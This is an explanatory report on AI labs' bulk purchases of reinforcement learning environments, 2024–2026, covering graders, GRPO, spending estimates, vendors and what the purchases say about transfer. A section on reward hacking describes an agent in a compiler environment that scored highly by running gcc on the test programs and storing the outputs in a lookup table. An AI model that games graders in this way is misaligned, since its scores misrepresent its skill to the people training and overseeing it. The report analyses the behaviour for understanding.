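# AI labs' bulk purchases of reinforcement learning environments, 2024–2026, as evidence about transfer

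## What a reinforcement learning environment is, and what transfer means

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting, such as a code repository or a working copy of a spreadsheet program, in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives scores. After each batch of attempts, reinforcement learning (RL) uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) now buy these environments in bulk from outside vendors. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

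The current wave of this training began with OpenAI's model o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 kept improving as the company used more computing power for RL. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, o1 trained on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check. A mathematics problem hardly needs an environment, because a program can compare the model's written answer with the right one. To train a model on office work, somebody first has to build a simulated office for it to work in.

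### One task, from instruction to weight update

One example from Barber and Denain is a copy of Excel, with the task of making a pivot table that shows revenue by region. A pivot table summarizes spreadsheet data by grouping rows and adding up a column, so ten thousand sales records become one line per region.

The environment here consists of the actions the model can take (reading a range of cells, inserting a table, typing a value) and everything that determines what those actions do, such as the files and the program's logic. The task is the instruction plus a grader, which in this case compares the model's finished workbook with a reference solution. Other graders run software tests or use a second model to judge the work against a list of criteria.

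Such tasks can come from real work. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took finished workbooks from two public collections, stripped out formulas, charts and pivot tables, and had a language model write instructions for putting them back. The original workbook was the answer. This produced 2,977 tasks, each with three instructions ranging from fully detailed to terse.

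A rollout is one attempt at a task. In one rollout the model finds the region and revenue columns and builds the right table. In another it adds up the wrong column, and in a third it runs out of turns before finishing. The grader gives the first rollout a 1 and the other two a 0. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to favour the choices that led to the 1.

Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built this loop around the real Microsoft Excel. They turned questions from a spreadsheet forum into 5,928 tasks. At each training step a small open model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, 1,024 rollouts in all, and every rollout had its own copy of the workbook. A server then opened each edited file in Excel, recalculated it and compared the answer cells with the reference, and a single wrong cell meant a score of zero. After 60 steps the model's success rate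 on SpreadsheetBench, a separate set of 912 spreadsheet tasks, had gone from 19.3% to 23.4%. (The gain that the team puts first starts from 12.0%, but much of it came from better instructions and tools, which the model received before any training.)

### When a task teaches nothing

The training software has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does this by comparing attempts at the same task with one another. In the simplest version, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) writes out, an attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the average score of its group. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. Suppose the model tries the pivot table 64 times:

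| Successes out of 64 | Group average | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (no successes) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | +0.92 | −0.08 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | (no failures) |

If none of the 64 attempts succeeds, every score equals the average and the model's weights don't change. The same happens if all 64 succeed. If five succeed, the update pushes the model strongly towards those five attempts and weakly away from each of the other 59. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of the scores, which makes a rare success count for more. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a formula for this, in which each success has a weight equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. That is about 3.4 in this case, compared with 1 when half the attempts succeed.

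Groups are often wasted because every attempt gets the same score. Koyluoglu (2026) notes in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that if a model solves a task with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, this happens with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. If the model solves a task 5 times in 64 on average, it learns nothing from a group of eight attempts about 52% of the time, and from a group of 64 less than 1% of the time. Koyluoglu found that a small untrained model got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems.

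A task's usefulness for training depends on the model as much as on the task, and a task stops being useful once the model solves it every time. A lab that wants to keep training therefore needs a supply of new, harder tasks, whatever it believes about transfer. This makes bulk buying weaker evidence that a lab expects little transfer.

### High scores without the skill

Training reinforces whatever behavior the grader scores highly. Suppose the pivot-table grader checks only the numbers in the result cells. A model could then get full marks by working out the totals some other way and typing them in as fixed values, but the user's table would be out of date as soon as the data changed. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as a key mark of a good environment.

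*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an environment for building a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. One agent had access to the test programs and to gcc, an existing compiler, so it ran gcc on the programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. As a defence, the environment already graded agents on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations changed only names and spacing, and the table matched all 518 copies. Slightly deeper changes, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table miss 98.6% of the time.

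Graders also give wrong scores without any such ingenuity from the model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a task of drawing a pelican with a bicycle, in which the automatic checks gave credit for bicycle-like shapes although the model had not learned to draw the bird. In both cases the score misrepresents what the model can do, and a skill the model never learned cannot transfer to other tasks.

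### What a buyer gets, and how to count it

People use "environment" and "task" loosely, which matters when interpreting the size of a purchase. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines an environment by its possible states, its actions and the rules that connect them. A task adds a goal, and one environment can hold any number of tasks. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) makes the written instruction part of the environment, so each new task counts as a new environment. The Excel setup of Chi and colleagues is one environment under the first definition and 5,928 under the second.

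The industry is no more consistent. Barber and Denain report that a single copy of an application might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains just one, because a code repository is easy to set up in a particular state. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, mixes the two patterns. It lists 4,417 general tool-use tasks across 1,827 synthetic environments, or about 2.4 tasks each. For its 24,667 coding tasks, the lab built "tens of thousands" of environments, which suggests roughly one per task. Its 50,275 search tasks all used real web search tools, so the number of environments means very little for them.

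"Thousands of environments" could therefore mean thousands of different programs, which would be an unusually wide range, or thousands of bug fixes in code repositories, which are variations on one kind of job. Only a count of different programs would be strong evidence of how many separate skills a lab thinks it has to pay for.

It is also hard to tell from outside how a lab uses an environment. The main use is RL. An employee of one startup said requests for RL were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking, which measures a model without changing its weights. Labs also use environments for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, in this case successful rollouts. SFT can work from a single good rollout, while RL needs several with different scores. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean more towards SFT because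 large-scale RL is hard to set up. Another, asked how customers divided their use between the two, said it "would be pretty hard to answer".

The same tasks can be used for both training and evaluation. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) took a checked set of 400 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, which Chi and colleagues used only as a test. They used 300 to produce examples for SFT and kept 100 for evaluation. If a lab buys an environment only for measurement, the purchase is not evidence about what the lab expects from training.

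### How far a skill might carry

Transfer is improvement on tasks that a model did not train on, caused by training on others. Suppose a lab trains a model on the revenue-by-region task, and on a few hundred like it, until it rarely fails. What else has improved? The candidates lie at different distances:

- **Another pivot table.** The model gets a different file and has to show costs by month.
- **Another spreadsheet job.** It has to write a formula that flags overdue invoices, or draw a chart. This may be farther off than it sounds. When Uniyal and colleagues tested six models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among them, formulas were the most tractable part of the work and pivot tables remained nearly unsolved.
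- **Another office program.** It has to make slides from a brief, or update a customer's record in a sales database. The buttons are all different, though a habit such as checking the result before stopping could still help.
- **A different occupation.** It has to find a fault in a piece of software, or review a contract.

Transfer is narrow if a model improves only on tasks that closely resemble the ones in training, such as the other pivot table, and broad if it improves on tasks with other tools, formats or occupations. The second item on the list is somewhere on the border, and the list is only a rough scale because the tool and the subject can change separately. Chi and colleagues also tested their model on professional tasks that stayed inside Excel. Its success rate on beginners' finance tasks rose from 15.6% to 29.3%, while on real-estate tasks it stayed at 1.1%.

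To measure transfer, researchers test a trained model on tasks held out of training. How to interpret the result depends largely on how similar these tasks are to the training tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests on similar tasks (shopping on eBay after training on Amazon) from tests with substantially different tools or goals (mathematics after shopping). They observe that much of the published evidence that RL generalizes comes from tests on similar tasks. In their preliminary experiments, scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose, so transfer can also be negative.

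There is a further trap in testing on held-out tasks from the same environment. As Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, point out, a model can earn rewards by picking up an environment's peculiarities: the format of its tools, the way its grader reads an answer, the template behind its instructions. The held-out tasks share all of these. A model could do well on them because it has learned this particular copy of Excel, and do no better in the real one. (The team works at Surge AI, which sells environments to labs.)

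If a lab expected practice with pivot tables to improve work on slides and sales records too, paying for a separate simulation of each would look wasteful, and a few good environments should be enough. If it expected improvement only on other pivot tables, it would have to buy enough environments for coverage, meaning that it has trained on something similar for most of the tasks it cares about. The labs are buying a great many environments, which might show that they expect only the nearer kinds of transfer. But a lab could also buy widely because it thinks variety produces a general skill, because environments cost little compared with the computing used to train on them, or because it wants better results on particular benchmarks and for particular customers.

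## How much the labs spend, and how well the figures are known

In September 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic might spend more than $1 billion on environments. *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* (2025), by the site's reporter Stephanie Palazzolo, described how AI developers were teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's support desk and Cerner's health records. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) repeated the figure that month, saying that Anthropic's leaders "have discussed" spending that much over the next year. Barber and Denain also describe the spending as something Anthropic had discussed.

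Anthropic's discussion of spending $1 billion doesn't show that it had budgeted or paid the money. The figure could have been a firm plan or the top end of a range. It is also unclear what the money was meant to cover. A vendor's environment usually comes with tasks, and experts often write those tasks, so a budget "for environments" might or might not include the experts' time. The year in question ended around September 2026, so later evidence could help show whether Anthropic spent the money.

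### Estimates from the following months

*Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field, reported that there were no good statistics on the labs' spending. Investors and industry insiders gave rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. But those estimates cover all kinds of training data, including older products such as human ratings of chatbot answers, and the share spent on environments is unknown.

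A month later, the venture capital firm Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments alone. These were for coding and for computer use, which means operating software through its interface as a person would. The firm expected this spending to grow three to five times into 2026. At that rate, $30 million would grow to between $90 million and $150 million, and even $90 million, about the most that "tens of millions" can mean, would grow to no more than $450 million.

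That is well short of $1 billion. Wing VC doesn't explain its estimate, but its essay is enthusiastic about the market's prospects, so it had little reason to understate the biggest customer's spending. The two figures may count different things. The $1 billion could include purchases from large data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which supply experts as well as environments, while Wing VC looked at vendors that focus on coding and computer use. Or Anthropic's leaders may have been discussing an ambition to spend far more than the company was spending at the time.

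OpenAI's spending is even harder to determine. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, believe that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data overall, though it buys from fewer vendors. Wing VC considers Anthropic the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Both could be right, since these environments are only part of data spending. Wing VC says of OpenAI only that it had signed several seven-figure contracts, for environments and human data together.

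Kourabi and Patel describe one OpenAI purchase in enough detail to estimate its cost. The company bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop and train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its users. Such copies often cost about $20,000 each, so 500 of them would cost $10 million. That would be 1% of the sum that Anthropic's leaders had discussed, and OpenAI can reuse the copies to train later models.

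Less is known about the other frontier labs' spending. According to Kourabi and Patel, researchers on separate teams drive Google DeepMind's purchases, which makes the total hard to work out from outside. xAI has hired its own AI tutors from the start, and their wages wouldn't appear in any count of purchases from vendors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data supplier Scale AI in June 2025. That is by far the largest sum discussed here, but it can't be read as a price for any quantity of environments, because Meta was buying a stake in a company and also hired its founder and several other key staff.

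### What a task costs

Most of the public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing. Four more people only checked whether the results were plausible. The 18 worked at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer model developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool). Barber and Denain don't name them or say how many came from each group.

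Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One of them, a founder, had "mostly" seen prices in that range, and a researcher at a neolab confirmed it. Their agreement gives the range some support, because founders sell tasks and neolabs buy them. Prices of $20,000 are rare and occur for especially complex software engineering tasks.

Labour accounts for much of this. People who write rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring a piece of work) told Dzieza and Field that a single one can easily take 10 hours or more. Surge has paid its contractors about $30 an hour, and at that rate 10 hours comes to about $300 in wages for the rubric alone. Lawyers or bankers cost more. Then somebody has to test the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that it took "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking. If a model never succeeds at the task, the vendor may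 also need a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible.

The simulated software is a separate expense. One interviewee put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. Barber and Denain cite SemiAnalysis's $20,000 figure for ordinary websites, so the two publications count as one source for that price. Quality largely explains the gap between the two prices. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many sellers have an AI model hastily generate a buggy copy of a website, which is then useless for training.

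A founder said that contracts were often worth seven figures a quarter or more, while a neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Neolabs usually have less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, which may explain the difference. None of the people Barber and Denain quote on prices is identified as working at a frontier lab, so their account may well omit the largest contracts.

Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At least three-quarters of the price of an exclusive task therefore pays for keeping it from competitors. According to Kourabi and Patel, most of the environment startups they list sell under exclusive contracts, so this premium could make up a large share of what the labs spend. The premium doesn't show how far a lab expects skills to transfer, because a lab would want to keep a good task from its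 rivals whether the task taught a narrow skill or a general one.

Evidence on how prices have changed since then is poor. Kourabi and Patel suspect that Anthropic works with many vendors partly to turn environments into a commodity and push some prices down. But the blogger tomwong001, in *The data industry is still immature*, repeats a claim that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. This is hearsay, and it needn't mean that prices have risen, because if $300,000 was the non-exclusive price for a copy of Slack, an exclusive one would already have cost between $1.2 million and $1.5 million.

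### What $1 billion would buy

At these prices, $1 billion goes a long way:

| If all the money went on | Price of each | Number bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | $200 to $2,000 | 500,000 to 5 million |
| Especially complex software tasks | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| Copies of websites | about $20,000 | about 50,000 |
| High-quality copies of complex products | about $300,000 | about 3,300 |

Half a million tasks is about 20 times the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek used to train V3.2, but perhaps not more than a frontier lab could use. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. If $200 to $2,000 is the non-exclusive price, a lab that insisted on exclusive rights to everything would get fewer tasks, between 100,000 and 1.25 million.

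No lab would spend the whole sum on one row of the table, and the mix matters more for the question of transfer than the total does. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on high-quality copies of complex products, at $300,000 per copy, each with 300 tasks at $1,000 per task. Each package costs $600,000, so the lab gets about 1,670 different products and 500,000 tasks. If a second lab spends $1 billion on bug-fixing tasks in code repositories, also at $1,000 each, it gets a million tasks in a single line of work. An outsider who saw only the totals could not tell the two purchases apart.

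Public sources don't give the real mix for any frontier lab. Contracts bundle environments with tasks, and the same vendors often sell other data too. Spending is a poor guide to how many tasks a lab has, because labs can make some tasks themselves at much lower cost. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub and ended with 21,336 tasks that passed its checks. They expect the labs to use similar methods. A lab that produced most of its coding tasks this way would spend its money on whatever it couldn't automate, so its purchases would look more varied than its training.

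### Did Anthropic spend the money?

Contract sizes allow a rough check on the $1 billion. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies in January 2026. If twelve of them each received "seven figures" a quarter, or roughly $1 million to $9 million, Anthropic was paying between $48 million and $432 million a year. That is close to the range that Wing VC's growth rate implies. To spend $1 billion a year with twelve vendors, Anthropic would have had to pay each about $21 million a quarter.

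By the spring of 2026, payments on that scale looked more plausible. In April, Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup ... Reaches $750 Million Valuation* (2026) reported that the annualized revenue of Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications, had grown from $1 million late in 2025 to more than $60 million. Her source was a person who knew about the company's fundraising talks. Fleet calculates annualized revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had taken in a little over $15 million that quarter from all its customers. Fleet was growing unusually fast, but if other vendors were growing nearly as fast, estimates from January were soon out of date.

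Firmer evidence came in July, from financial documents rather than anonymous estimates. Weinberg and Hornstein (2026), in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, reported that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor's top customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These figures are actual sales, whereas the $1 billion was only under discussion. But they cover everything Mercor sells, not just reinforcement learning environments, and SiliconANGLE notes that the company passes a significant part of its revenue to the experts who prepare the data.

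Estimates for the whole market are no more helpful. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), an essay calling for a data-collection effort on the scale of the largest computing projects, Will DePue estimates that data vendors sell roughly $7 billion a year in total, excluding the labs' internal work. That is less than the $10 billion or more that Dzieza and Field heard for 2025, although both pieces describe a growing market. Sources disagree even about past sales, with Dzieza and Field giving Scale AI's 2024 revenue as $870 million and Kourabi and Patel giving it as more than $1.4 billion. If five companies made nearly all of DePue's $7 billion in purchases, they would spend an average of about $1.4 billion each on all kinds of data combined. Anthropic could spend $1 billion of that on environments, but it would have little left for other data unless it spent much more than the average.

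DePue also forecasts that labs will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, about fourteen times his current figure. He argues that public data is running out and that labs should come to spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on collecting more. He bases the forecast on what he expects labs to need, not on any lab's plans.

The published figures from company accounts are too coarse to show what the labs spend on environments, though accounts should in principle be better evidence than the sources above. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on audited documents, gives OpenAI's research and development costs for 2024 as a single line of $7.81 billion. For 2025 TechSpot reports $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Assuming that OpenAI counts data as research and development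 and bought none from Microsoft, it spent at most about $8.6 billion on data in 2025. This ceiling is very loose, because the $8.6 billion also includes researchers' salaries and any computing bought from other suppliers.

Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, about a month after the end of the year over which it had discussed spending $1 billion on environments. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) doesn't mention such spending. Two days later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). His ten main takeaways include $131 billion of money on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, but no figure for data or environments. Spending on data could be too small to make such a short list. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion.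 At that rate $1 billion a year is about 1.5% of revenue, and Anthropic could have spent that much without it standing out in the headline figures.

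## Who builds the environments: vendors, in-house teams and open hubs

By January 2026, more than 35 companies had formed to sell environments to AI labs, according to Kourabi and Patel. Older data-labelling companies also sell them, the labs build some themselves, and makers of business software seem to help model their own products. Public hubs offer other environments that anyone can use. Vendors are the most visible source because they announce their funding and talk to reporters, but what a lab buys from them is only part of what it trains on.

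### Startups that specialize in environments

Kourabi and Patel describe companies at the simple end of the market that hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a site like DoorDash, then sell the copy to labs. Fleet does something similar with business software such as Salesforce and Excel. A company like Fleet can keep selling new tasks for a copy it has already built. In the spring of 2026, according to The Information, Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, more than seven times its previous one. The article's headline presents that valuation as already reached, but the text describes only talks.

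Mechanize, founded in 2025, builds a small number of detailed coding environments and has reportedly worked with Anthropic. In these environments, agents add features, deploy applications and debug unfamiliar code, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). One test gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that runs the console's games on another machine. A task like this involves far more work than a typical bug fix, so counting environments would understate what a buyer gets from Mechanize.

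Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026. By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company, which had about 35 people, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Google would get a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hire some of the staff. The deal had gone through by September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026), published by a Chinese news site. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder, had joined Google DeepMind, reportedly with more than ten engineers, and Mechanize continued under a new chief executive.

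The final price isn't known. A price of $1.5 billion would be about $43 million per employee, and the same sum would buy 5,000 high-quality replicas of a product like Slack. Google was surely paying more for people and know-how than for finished environments. The deal is therefore good evidence that Google wanted to catch up in coding, but we can infer little from it about how many environments Google thinks it needs.

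Bespoke Labs simulates whole companies, with large codebases, server logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads. An agent has to combine information from all of these to complete a job, working for hours or days. In July 2026, the company announced $40 million of funding, including an earlier seed round (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Wing VC, which published one of the main estimates of Anthropic's spending, led the newer round and so has a financial interest in the market. The other backers include Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind and people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

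Halluminate sells only finance environments. It tests models on financial work and builds environments around their failures. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a benchmark of 88 tasks based on private-equity deals, on which the best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. In one task, the agent had to mark up a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms changed during the task, and the agent had to follow the latest instructions without altering the provisions that were supposed to stay the same.

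Halluminate's annualized revenue is in the "mid-eight figures", or roughly $50 million. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers. If those four accounted for all the revenue, each would pay about $3 million a quarter on average, which fits the seven-figure contracts that founders described to Barber and Denain.

Wu estimates that the company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training, which would make them 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. A vendor has an interest in saying that its customers will need replacements, but the claim is consistent with how the training works, since a task that a model always solves no longer changes its weights.

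Wu also told Shao that simulating an investment banker's work is fundamentally different from simulating a software engineer's. This remark is about the work of building environments, so it isn't evidence of narrow transfer. A company would need bankers to write good banking tasks even if training on those tasks also made a model a better programmer.

### Data companies that moved in

Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as experts' ratings of a model's answers. Barber and Denain report that all four now sell environments as well. One founder said their advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that when a lab needs a lot of tasks quickly, they can staff the project faster than the lab could hire. Another founder said the difficulty lay in managing experts and checking their work, and that finding them wasn't especially hard.

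Shao reports that Scale AI, another of these companies, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. This is a share of projects, not revenue, but it suggests that environments had become a large part of the data business within about a year of the first reports.

Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and the grading criteria, but others have to supply the software in which the work takes place. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which made such software, for an undisclosed sum. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, compares Deeptune's products, in which agents practise using Excel, Salesforce and Slack, to flight simulators. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had put his own money into Deeptune a few months earlier and told Lazarus that a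 purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation".

The vendor Deeptune recreated hundreds of different enterprise applications in two years, but any one lab may have bought only a few of these copies.

Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Deeptune already supplied frontier labs and that Mercor was one of its customers. If Mercor resold Deeptune's environments to the labs, adding up the two companies' sales would count some of the labs' money twice. Estimates of the whole market could easily contain the same error.

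Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its expert contractors, according to a Chinese summary of its financial documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% in 2027 as it grows and changes what it sells. Copied software could help raise the margin, because a company can sell access to the same copy of Salesforce more than once (unless the contract is exclusive), but it has to pay a lawyer for every hour of work.

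Mercor also plans to depend less on the labs, and forecasts that by 2028 startups and large companies will bring it more revenue than foundation model makers. It raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) pitched a future in which ordinary businesses train open models on their own workflows. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. Investors who believe this may be paying for demand from banks and insurers as much as from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a vendor's high valuation is weak evidence of how much the frontier labs want to buy.

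### Why labs also build their own

One founder told Barber and Denain there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", meaning labs were moving the work to their own data teams. Anthropic and xAI had advertised jobs building environments. Smaller developers also build their own. Cursor can turn its users' data into training tasks, which an outside vendor couldn't do.

Barber and Denain give three reasons. The first is that a lab that hires its own people avoids paying a vendor's margin. As a rough guide, Mercor's accounts show that about $67 of every $100 a lab pays it goes to the experts, leaving $33 for Mercor. The lab couldn't save the full $33, because it would have to recruit and supervise the experts itself. It might save very little on a short project that needs fifty tax accountants for six weeks.

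Labs also want to keep their training priorities secret. The tasks a lab orders show what its next model is supposed to be good at, and a vendor with several customers sees the orders from each of them. In March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Lazarus, the data included internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its RL pipelines.

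Accounts of how Mercor's customers responded to the breach conflict. Foody said in July that every frontier lab had expanded its relationship with Mercor since then. But Dina (2026) reported at the time, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, and later that month 茄子 wrote that Meta still hadn't resumed work. Foody may not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor's annualized revenue still doubled to $2 billion in the first half of the year, so the breach can't have deterred its other customers much.

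The third reason is expertise. A lab knows more about AI research than any vendor does, so it makes sense for the lab to build AI research tasks itself. It is less likely to employ many bankers or nurses. If labs build the AI research tasks and buy the others, AI research will make up a smaller share of their purchases than of their training, and banking a larger one. An outsider who looked only at the purchases would overestimate how much of the training covers distant occupations.

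Google's deal with Mechanize brought the company's builders in-house and gave Google a licence to their technology. According to IT之家, the employees who joined Google work mainly on mid-training, a stage after a model's first training on large amounts of text. Barber and Denain found that some labs use successful rollouts from environments as training examples at this stage. A company known for RL environments may therefore be useful to a lab for something other than RL.

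### Companies that make the original software

The company that makes Slack knows its interface and edge cases best. Barber and Denain point to a wave of partnerships between labs and software companies. For example, Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think the software companies probably often help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the terms. A partnership could also be just a connection that lets a chatbot place an order.

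A software company has a clear reason to help, since an agent that has practised on its product will probably use it well. Salesforce has even invested in Mercor, which now owns Deeptune's copies of applications like Salesforce's own. Amazon, by contrast, blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a tool that shops on users' behalf. A lab that wants its model to shop on a site like Amazon's may therefore have to buy or build a copy, even if it expects skills to transfer well.

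### Generating environments automatically

All of these builders can now automate part of the work. Automation began with coding, where pipelines like SWE-rebench turn GitHub code changes into tasks. DeepSeek has also generated synthetic environments for general tool use.

New vendors are automating task creation from the start. E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* describes environments built from real market data, where a program generates financial research tasks that require the agent to develop a profitable trading strategy. The company, a small startup backed by Y Combinator, argues that such tasks never become too easy, because successful trading makes the market more efficient and old strategies stop working. If so, this would avoid Wu's problem of having to double the complexity every few months. But historical market data doesn't react to an agent's trades, so the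 argument only holds if E.env keeps adding new data or simulates the market's reaction.

Professional work is harder to automate because there is no simple test for whether a legal memo is good. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) notes that research on synthetic tasks has so far focused on work a program can check, with coding usually the largest share. The company extended the approach to finance, law, consulting and operations, where a task might require a due-diligence memo or a lawsuit chronology, and each task needs its own grading standard. After RL on a large set of these tasks, an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, improved on all six knowledge-work benchmarks the company ran, by an average of 4.1 points.

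If a lab can produce legal and financial tasks this way, it has less reason to buy them at hundreds of dollars each. Vendors can use the same methods, so they would not become redundant. Foody says Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, presumably excluding its contractors, who cost far more. Labs may then mainly buy accurate copies of complicated products and the judgment of experienced professionals, which software is still bad at producing. If labs bought fewer ordinary tasks, that would not show that they had come to expect broader transfer, because they might be generating those tasks themselves.

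### Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

Prime Intellect trains open models. It also helps customers train their own agents, as the company's Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann explain on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. In 2025 it opened the Environments Hub, a public site where anyone can publish an environment or use somebody else's. According to The Decoder, the company did this because large labs were spending millions on private environments, which it thought would make it harder for open projects to compete.

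According to Prime Intellect's documentation, an entry on the Hub consists of a dataset of tasks, a harness, and scoring rules that serve as the grader. The harness is the software that presents each task to a model, gives it tools and collects its answer. The three parts are bundled in a Python package that a user can install with one command. A package called math-python, for example, lets a model attempt mathematics problems using Python code. The site keeps old versions, runs automatic checks on new uploads, and counts how many people use each environment.

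Prime Intellect pays bounties for environments it wants. It lists them in a published spreadsheet, and a contributor who picks one writes the code, submits it for review and receives the bounty once the reviewers accept it. Under the company's guidelines, the environment must run in the standard evaluation tool without special configuration, and contributors must include samples of a model's output. The company also warns against "vibe-coded slop", meaning careless AI-written code. A lab researcher had the same complaint about commercial vendors.

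In October 2025, about two months after its launch, the Hub held more than 400 environments. Prime Intellect had reviewed more than 80 of them, or roughly one in five. The company also committed "hundreds of thousands" of dollars in grants to expand the collection. At the price Barber and Denain heard, even $900,000 would buy only three high-quality copies of a product like Slack, so the Hub could hardly match what labs buy privately through grants alone.

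Many of the entries Prime Intellect requests are versions of existing benchmarks. Its grant announcement lists popular evaluation suites first among the things it would pay for, ahead of reproductions of published papers. Barber and Denain's list of bounties also includes AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, and questions from textbooks. Prime Intellect regards an evaluation and an RL environment as basically the same thing, and a benchmark already has tasks and scoring rules, so a contributor mostly has to write the harness. Benchmarks may be prominent on the Hub because they are easy to adapt, so their prominence is weak evidence of whether frontier labs aim their private orders at benchmarks.

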